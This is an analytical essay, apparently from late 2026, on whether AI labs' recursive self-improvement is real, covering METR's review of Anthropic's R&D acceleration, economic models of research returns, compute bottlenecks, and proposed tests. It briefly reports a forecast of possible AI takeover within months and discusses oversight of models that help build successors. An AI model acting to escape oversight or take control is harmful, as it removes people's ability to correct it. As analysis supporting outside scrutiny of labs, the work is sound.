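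Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing exactly what is driving the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own, but it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

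People who follow the subject closely reacted very differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and changed his mind only slightly, and he was surprised that so many people found the result surprising. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which runs to about 100 pages.

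On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to release its own analysis in the coming weeks of how fast its AI is progressing. The analysis is meant to cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models.

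## Whether the improvement loop can sustain itself

Anthropic's models began to improve faster while the company was also hiring people and buying chips. The feedback claim is about what would happen if it stopped doing both. If better models alone then kept progress accelerating, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues would call this a self-sustaining acceleration (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Automating all the research would not guarantee it, because improvements get harder to find once the easiest ones have been made.

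### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to set these two forces against each other. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *S* be research effort. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues adapt from the economist Charles Jones,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from farming to semiconductors needed more and more research to keep progress steady, so β is normally above zero.

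Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research, so *S* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *S* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

In this model, growth speeds up with each doubling of *A* if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio, the returns to research (*r*), is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

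Take λ = 1 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| Doubling | Time it takes if *r* = 0.7 | Time it takes if *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 8 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 5 months |
| All five | 9.9 years | 3.5 years |

With *r* = 0.7, the first doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort but makes further gains 2.7 times as hard to find, so the growth rate falls by about a quarter. With *r* = 1.4, further gains become only 1.6 times as hard to find, and the growth rate rises by about a fifth. Software still becomes 32 times as efficient within ten years when *r* = 0.7, so an *r* below 1 does not imply stagnation.

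If the faster loop carried on in the same way, efficiency would become infinite after about five and a half years. That can't happen, because the twenty-first doubling would have to take a week, and companies can't train and test a new model in a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the general point that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which he thinks people have neglected. An *r* above 1 is therefore a reason to expect acceleration, but a much weaker reason to expect growth that reaches infinity.

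### Estimates of *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the best-known case for an explosion. They expect automation to make AI progress much faster than it is today, and ask whether progress would keep accelerating. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that progress had probably been faster, which puts *r* above 1.

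Cunningham and colleagues get a value of almost exactly 1. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first growth rate divided by the second, and they assume that both triple every year. They admit that this is very rough, and the published estimates they collect show how rough. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Dividing each estimate of efficiency growth by each of those rates gives these values:

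| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles every year | *r* if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5x | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an older estimate | 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 |

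The estimates in this table are consistent with either a loop that dies out or one that accelerates. They differ partly because they cover different things. Pretraining is only one stage of training, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages. Estimating the newest models' efficiency also requires knowing how much computing power was used to train them, which nobody outside the companies knows.

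Effort is just as hard to measure. Eth and Davidson counted researchers, but the companies were also adding chips for experiments. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the chips, in which case *r* for researchers alone is lower than it looks.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to an explosion is that an automated researcher still has to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the sceptic's argument. A company with unlimited researchers could choose and design its experiments perfectly, but that would be a one-time gain. After that, ideas would keep getting harder to find, each would take more computing power, and a company with a fixed number of chips would slow down.

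The precise version uses a formula from economics for output that needs two inputs. With equal weights,

*S* = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which Kwa also varied in his estimate of Anthropic's uplift. Suppose a company keeps its chips and multiplies its research labour:

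| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.16x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33x | 30x | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a million automated researchers would be worth barely more than ten times the present staff. Effort would level off while ideas kept getting harder to find, so no value of *r* could sustain the acceleration. An elasticity of 1 is less restrictive, but doubling the labour still raises effort by only 41%. That halves the effective value of *r*, so the loop would need an *r* above 2 to speed up, and would slow down at 1.4.

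Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. It is hard to estimate because companies have always added researchers and chips together. Staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the records contain little evidence about what happens when one grows a hundredfold and the other doesn't grow. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR said about bottlenecks.

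Better software lets the same chips run more experiments, and a clever researcher can sometimes learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Both could help the improvement loop sustain itself, but they help much less if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, and it is unclear whether they do.

A shortage of chips could also limit progress at the training stage. Some research suggests that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which algorithms improve capability only up to a level set by the size of the training run. Companies would then have to build more data centres before they could use most of what their automated researchers found. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building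 large models. If chips ran short, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms.

Hardware doesn't have to stay fixed. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for making still better models. This loop already exists, though it is slower than a software-only loop. AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, and how much they can raise depends on what investors expect. A promise of RSI can therefore help raise money for the chips that RSI would need, even if the promise is not well founded.

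### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that twice the software efficiency means twice the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a chain that people could in principle measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their calculation works roughly like this:

1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
2. Those extra points make research more productive.
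3. If *r* is 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last.
4. So 4.5 points must double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The improvement loop has probably not been sustaining itself. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At this rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by nearly 50%, but the loop needs a 100% increase to sustain itself.

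Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the shortfall is much larger than the factor of less than two implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He calculates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues took the reported uplift of 4 at face value to make the case for the loop as favorable as possible, and they call it very likely an overestimate. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 gives about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop would need to sustain itself. His rule that computing power accounts for nearly half of research speed lowers that to about a tenth. These results match Naam's range, though he may have reached it another way. The difference between the two estimates therefore depends mostly on how far one believes what staff say about their own productivity.

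Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached about three hours at the same success rate, and extrapolating from ECI scores would put GPT-5.6 Sol at about four. The tasks differ, as Naam says, but a sixteenfold gap is too large to ignore. An automated researcher has to string many such tasks together. If it succeeded at each one 86% of the time, it would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time, unless it corrected its mistakes.

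METR's attempt to estimate the cost of AI research supports the same conclusion. In the public race to train a small language model as fast as possible, each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 of human work. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. A company whose agents stall like this can't get much more progress by running them for longer.

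All these figures are averages over a period when models were improving quickly, and the next point may be worth more than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff and found Claude's better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. So Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself now, but is getting stronger and might soon be strong enough.

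### Gains that leak away or run out

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is changing research work abruptly. Coding assistants have made some very hard problems in scaling up models approachable. He still doesn't expect a fast takeoff. One reason to agree with him is that the research loop is lossy, meaning that part of each improvement can be lost at many points. If each of the loop's six steps passed on 90% of an improvement, only 53% would reach the next model.

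Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts this loss into an equation. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. For AI research,

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / rise in difficulty

When the loop's reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, but when it is below 1, the effects die away. Losing 47% of each gain would reduce a reproduction number of 1.5 to 0.8, which is too low to sustain the loop.

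This formula doesn't include how fast a company is progressing. More money, chips and staff speed everything up, including the rate at which ideas get harder, so they can produce very rapid progress in a loop that would never sustain itself. A loop can also pass 1 and at first look like ordinary acceleration. Burtsev therefore thinks we can't tell which kind of loop we have from a steep line on a chart of benchmark scores.

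The delay between models also matters, because an improvement helps only once it is built into a finished model. With a reproduction number of 1.4 and six months between models, the effects of an improvement can grow at most 1.4-fold every six months, or about twofold a year. Extra computing power can raise this limit only by shortening the six months.

A strong loop may also weaken over time. In his main example, Burtsev assumes that difficulty rises as research uses up the potential of the current approach. It starts at 2, reaches 4 when half of the potential has gone and 10 when four fifths has gone. If the surviving gain stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5, so the acceleration stops when about three fifths of the potential has gone. In this case, an AI company would have a few years of very rapid progress and then slow down, unless somebody found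 a new approach that extended the potential.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts for a more mundane reason: AI helps with some parts of training far more than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts it can't improve then limit the overall gain. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can at most double in speed. Many of the gains from automated search so far have been in parts with such limits.

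A less reassuring result of Burtsev's is that the industry could sustain an acceleration that no company could sustain alone, because improvements spread between companies through published papers, shared software and people changing jobs. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and each picks up 0.4 from the other, together they reach 1.1, which is above the 1 needed to sustain the acceleration.

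### The fast view

Patel expects the loop to become strong very soon. In November 2026 he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, or possibly a couple of months. His main reason is progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He also points out that the heaviest users of AI among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 in one summer.

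In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks that AI systems that are good at machine-learning research would make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

That is about six years of progress. If software efficiency normally triples each year and training compute quadruples, effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year, or 21.5 times in six years. If chips still supplied two of those doublings in the fast year, better methods would have to supply the other 19.5. They supply 1.6 in an ordinary year, so research would have to go about twelve times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, this would take nearly 100 times as much research labour on the same chips, and more as ideas got harder to find. A company that had automated its researchers might well be able to run that many. But at an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would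 more than double the speed of research. So Patel's forecast depends heavily on the compute bottleneck being mild.

It also depends on whether gains in measurable skills make models better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could speed up while models improved slowly at work that is hard to check.

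Cindy Wu, whom Patel quotes, objects that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that plenty of good measures exist. Researchers could test how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that learning methods tend to generalise. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it also turned out to be good at producing images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models now help with many other tasks.

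His answer on data is more original. Sceptics say that better models need better data, which only experts in each field can supply. Patel paid for a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without knowing any other field, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

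This is good evidence that automated research could improve pretraining data. It is less informative about later stages of training, where companies spend heavily on exercises written by experts. The video-game test is easy to score but would be slow to use in a search, since each attempt requires training a model first. A company can also have an excellent test for a new learning method without any idea what the method would be.

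Other forecasters have moved in Patel's direction. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI R&D in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two well-known opponents about the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still said about 20%.

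### What has changed since September

Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's finding affects the calculation more than the word "twice" suggests. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the whole acceleration must have come from better methods and data. On the same assumptions as before, twice the old pace is 7.2 doublings of effective compute a year. Training compute still supplies two of these, which leaves 5.2 for everything else, against 1.6 in the past. Progress in methods would be more than three times as fast. (At the bottom of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, it would be 1.7 times as fast.)

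So the assumption that efficiency triples every year looks out of date, at least for Anthropic. This doesn't show whether *r* is higher than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because effort has been growing faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress became three times as fast because effort grew much faster, returns might be no better than before, and could be worse.

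The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff has also doubled, to about 12, between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If the internal model were five ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, that would be a gain of 15% per point, right at the threshold; if it were ten points ahead, the gain would be 7%. Allowing for chips by Greenblatt's rule roughly halves both gains. The uplift figures come from the emoji polls that METR considers very weak evidence, and they measure what people get done, which is only part of research effort. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the loop has become self-sustaining, but the sceptics' margin is smaller than it was in September.

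METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2 together with twice the chips doubles the speed of research, but the uplift alone would raise it by only 46%. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball of OpenAI reports a similar complaint from other sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

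If Tadepalli is right, a good part of the acceleration depends on Anthropic continuing to add chips, so that part isn't self-sustaining. However, his argument doesn't show that the loop through money and chips is weak, because AI made the extra chips worth buying.

Naam's evidence is also slightly out of date, since his OpenAI figures stop in July. But even in October, the company's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, still far below the reliability he thinks the loop needs.

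On balance, the newer data weaken but don't refute the claim that, for the best internal models, the loop falls short of sustaining itself by a factor of 5 to 10. The data fit a loop somewhat below the threshold and, less well, one just above it.

### Ideas as a quantity

Every version of the model treats progress as a single number that research effort raises. Like Anthropic's compute multipliers, that number doesn't distinguish between gains from tuning and gains from a new approach. This is reasonable for estimating how fast AI models will improve, but it is a poor guide to whether AI will find the ideas that people lack.

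Estimates of *r* are based on a history of occasional large discoveries and many small ones. People made nearly all of them, and some of the large ones probably made later small ones possible. If automated researchers turned out to be excellent at tuning but poor at finding new approaches, their returns could match the historical ones for a while and then fall well below them, and no one could have predicted the drop from past growth rates.

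Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents might make concrete progress on benchmarks yet remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as a method that lets models learn efficiently in new surroundings. They add that this limit might not hold, because a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover such a method along the way. A model that learns efficiently would also do better on the benchmarks.

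Even with *r* above 1, progress within the current approach could therefore accelerate for years without producing a successor to it. A person or a single lucky run of an AI system could equally well produce a successor while *r* was still below 1. Cunningham and colleagues have yet to include research taste and vision in their model.

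## Evidence that would tell research progress from marketing

If AI systems are becoming good at AI research, each new model should reduce the resources needed to find the next improvement, more of the methods in released models should come from AI, and outsiders who see a company's private records should find roughly what it has claimed in public. If talk of recursive self-improvement is mostly marketing, models may still improve quickly because companies keep buying chips and hiring people, but people will have had most of the ideas, and outside checks will support less than the companies claimed.

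Much of the evidence people quote fits both accounts. A company's benchmark scores, its share of AI-written code and the money it raises could all go up whether it is making research progress or only marketing itself. A company may also be exaggerating real progress, so the most useful tests measure how much AI contributes, not only whether it does.

### A milestone that somebody else marks

A company can announce in advance what its system will do, by what date, and what would count as failure, then let outsiders judge the result. OpenAI's AI research intern had a definition and a deadline, but OpenAI judged the result itself. The Indian Express reported that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards the AI researcher it plans for March 2028, but it is hard to say what would count as weak progress.

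A stricter version of that target might set a deadline of 31 March 2028. By then, the system would work on 40 research questions from an outside panel, with a fixed budget and no human help, and the company's own researchers would work on the same questions. The company would meet the target if judges who didn't know who wrote each paper rated at least 20 of the system's papers as good as the researchers' or better.

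The target also has to stay fixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D among the policy changes since the previous report. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should then also report how its models perform against the old one.

Meeting such a milestone would be good evidence for the autonomy claim but much weaker evidence for the feedback claim.

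### The newest model against an older one

A randomised experiment could show how much research progress AI caused. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, so a company could instead assign each new project at random to a team with its newest model or a team with the model from six months earlier. Every project would get the same number of chips. Engineers who didn't know which team had done the work would then decide which results to adopt and measure how much computing power each one saved.

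This also suits RSI better than a comparison with no AI at all, since the feedback claim depends on what each generation of models adds. If the teams with the newer model found more improvements worth adopting, that would be strong evidence for it. If they wrote more code and ran more experiments but found no more improvements, the productivity gains that staff report would look hollow. (Teams would share tools and talk over lunch, so the experiment would probably understate the effect.)

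Projects vary so much in length that the company would need to compare many of them to detect a speed-up. If most take between half and twice the median time, about 32 projects would usually be enough to detect a doubling of speed. A 1.5-fold speed-up would take nearly 100 projects to detect, and a 1.2-fold one more than 450. If staff are right in believing that AI makes them 12 times as productive, the company should see a difference fairly soon.

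### More chips for some teams, fewer for others

Nobody knows how badly a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers, and historical data haven't settled the question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that researchers and chips can replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for the size of the largest models at the time, the same data suggested that they can't.

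Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, therefore want researchers to test these assumptions directly. One of their proposals is to randomise computing budgets. Their own rough estimate of *r*, the returns to research, shows why the result would matter. They put yearly growth, in natural logarithms, at about 1.3 for research chips (3.7-fold), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for software efficiency (threefold). If chips have a weight of two thirds in research and staff one third,

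*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

When a company multiplies its researchers but not its chips, only the staff term grows, and it accounts for a third of the formula. The effective value of *r* then falls to about 0.3, far below the 1 required for the loop to accelerate. At the same growth rates, the loop would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if the weight of chips were below about 0.16.

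A company could measure that weight by doubling the chips of randomly chosen teams and seeing how much more they achieved. Their output should rise by about 59% if the weight is two thirds, and by about 12% if it is 0.16. A result near 12% would strongly support the case for a software-only explosion, while one near 59% would mean that much of the promised progress has to wait for new data centres.

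The weight might change once a company had far more researchers per chip than any has today, so it would be worth cutting some teams to a tenth of their usual chips to see whether good researchers can make up for the loss by designing better experiments.

### Holding people and chips constant

Benchmark scores mix the effects of better methods with those of larger training runs. One way to separate them is to measure how much training a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A higher rate in future would show that methods were improving faster. But a company could achieve that by hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments, so the claim that AI is speeding up its own improvement needs a stricter test.

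To test whether self-improvement sustains itself, a company could keep a team's staff and supply of chips constant and change only the AI model the team works with. The team would record how long it took to find each further 10% saving in computing power. If the intervals got shorter as the models improved, self-improvement would be sustaining itself, at least on that scale. If they got longer, the company's faster progress elsewhere would probably be due more to its spending.

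Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to two difficulties in designing this test. Most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Much of the measured gain may also come from a few changes that reduce computing needs more in larger models, so a test on GPT-2-sized models would miss most of their benefit. Ho and Whitfill suggest isolating the role of data and running studies at several scales.

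To isolate the role of data, researchers could train the old method and the new one on both old and new data. Suppose that, to reach the same performance, the old method needs 100 units of computing power on the old data and 20 on the new data, while the new method needs 50 and 10. The new data then cuts the computing power needed by a factor of five, and the new method cuts it by a factor of two. An AI system that produced the new data would still have made a real contribution to the next model, but investors who expected a new algorithm would be disappointed.

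### Recursive gain

Sunehag proposes a criterion for RSI based on work rather than elapsed time. Recursive gain is positive if a system contributes to a successor that needs less work to find another improvement of similar size. It is also positive if the successor finds a bigger improvement than its predecessor did, using equal resources and knowing no more about the task. A process qualifies as RSI only if such gains continue throughout a series of systems, each helping to produce the next.

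Suppose model A uses 1,000 chip-hours to find a 10% saving, which goes into model B. Model B finds another 10% saving in 800 chip-hours, and model C finds a third 10% saving in 640. Recursive gain is positive at each step. Now suppose model B needs 1,500 chip-hours instead, but the company gives it four times as many chips. Model B still finds its saving in well under half the time model A took, so outsiders see an acceleration even though the second saving took more chip-hours than the first.

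Progress of this second kind is real and may continue for years, but it is not self-sustaining because it stops accelerating when the company can no longer add chips fast enough. In the simple model of the loop, each doubling of efficiency takes less work than the last only if *r* is above 1. Measuring recursive gain would therefore show directly what economists have been trying to infer from uncertain growth rates.

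It's less clear what to count as work. Sunehag points out that the computation needed for each improvement can rise while human effort falls, so a company would have to publish both. Successor models also benefit from work done elsewhere. Developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and some public code ends up in training data. A fair comparison would give both generations of models the same outside material.

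The ignition test by Srikanth and colleagues came fairly close to this kind of measurement for agent software, but it had too few runs to be conclusive.

### Tracing each method to its source

A company could pass all these tests with ideas that came mostly from people. To find out who had the ideas, it would need to keep dated records of who or what proposed each change it adopts in a released model, and what instructions any AI system had received. Outside researchers under confidentiality agreements would rate the novelty of each change without knowing where it came from. They would also check for unacknowledged borrowing, which experts often found in the AI proposals of 2024.

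Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. A simple count would mislead. If AI proposed 40 changes that each saved 0.5% of the computing power, and people proposed ten that each saved 10%, AI would have proposed 80% of the changes but contributed about 16% of the total saving (measured in logarithms, so that the savings add up).

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a useful start, but it measures only how much of the work AI does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% in that title is work at AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

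A high-level prompt can already contain the idea. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who says some very promising directions were discovered because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is a large benefit, but the ideas in that description came from people.

If AI's share of the savings rose with each release, and the raters judged some of its changes to be new methods, that would be solid evidence that AI can be a source of new ideas. If people were still proposing nearly every change that saved more than a few percent, AI would be a very good assistant, but the companies would have little reason yet to claim that it will produce the next big idea.

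### More unpublished questions

The log would cover research that people mostly direct. Larger versions of the trials by Kirgis and colleagues would show what agents can do alone. Their agents failed on both unpublished questions they were given, but even an agent that succeeds three times in four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. Sixty failures in a row would be stronger evidence of a low success rate, because an agent with a true success rate of just 5% would have less than a 5% chance of failing all sixty.

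Testing 60 questions at $3,000 each for calls to the model would cost $180,000, plus chips and grading. That is a small sum for a large AI company. To improve on the earlier trials, the design should have researchers who haven't seen the original answers work on the same questions, keep graders from knowing which papers came from AI, and let agents report that they found nothing. Organisers would need new questions for each generation of models, because the old answers would have been published by then.

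A success rate that rose towards the human one over several generations of models would be strong evidence that they are acquiring research judgement. If the rate stayed flat while the papers became longer and better presented, companies would seem to be extrapolating from automatically scored tasks to work at which their models had not improved.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have already compared some of Anthropic's statements with the evidence behind them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

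METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. It also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI R&D before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

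The dispute in the August report was about a threshold that Anthropic has set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Crossing the threshold therefore brings demanding obligations.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested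 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public statements were still cautious in September, when it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

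Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest stock-market filing that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. In an earlier press account, the company said only that it might soon do so. Anthropic has not announced any response beyond evaluating the implications.

These findings count against the simplest version of the marketing charge. A company inventing an acceleration to sell shares would not have had private figures showing one, and would hardly have described 1.97 in public as less than two. But the risk reports had a different purpose from the roadshow. Anthropic tells investors how much Claude will do, but in a safety report it must argue that its models are not yet dangerous, and a figure below the threshold spares it the obligations that come with crossing it. An understatement is what one would expect from that incentive.

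None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. The statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, and METR's range for the acceleration in October runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. The reviews show that a sincere company can choose wording that leaves readers with the wrong impression, in either direction. They give good reason to believe the acceleration is real, but not to rely on the company's public description of it.

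### The cost of proving it

The most convincing way to show that an AI system found a better training method is to publish the method, but that also gives it to every rival. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions and added that faster rivals would worsen the risks METR worries about.

The public debate therefore concentrates on the weaker evidence. Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he thinks Anthropic's benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez reports both arguments, and both may be right, but critics can only challenge the evidence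 they can see.

Companies could publish aggregate figures without revealing their methods. Besides AI's share of technical advances, Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and how R&D spending is split among people, data, chips for experiments and running AI models. They think companies could feasibly share these figures. Anthropic evidently disagrees about at least some of them, since it redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. It does want other companies to publish measurements like its automation index, Business Today reports, though it admits that nobody has standardised the methods and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

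A company could also keep the log of adopted methods secret for two years but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it now, so that anyone could confirm later that nobody had altered it. By then, rivals would already know most of the methods. But if RSI is working, two years is far too long to wait. As Brinsa observes, when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

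### Who could do the checking

Evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence it would never publish, and see it while it still matters. How far outsiders should trust their conclusions depends on the terms they work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. METR had far wider access for its assessment of acceleration, and it could reveal that redactions existed.

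McCandlish says that assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has since promised, but that it is a good illustration of why they are useful. Evaluators who stayed in the company could watch projects as they happened and keep the log of ideas themselves. Their main weakness is that the company can withdraw its invitation, which gives it some influence over them even if it never does so.

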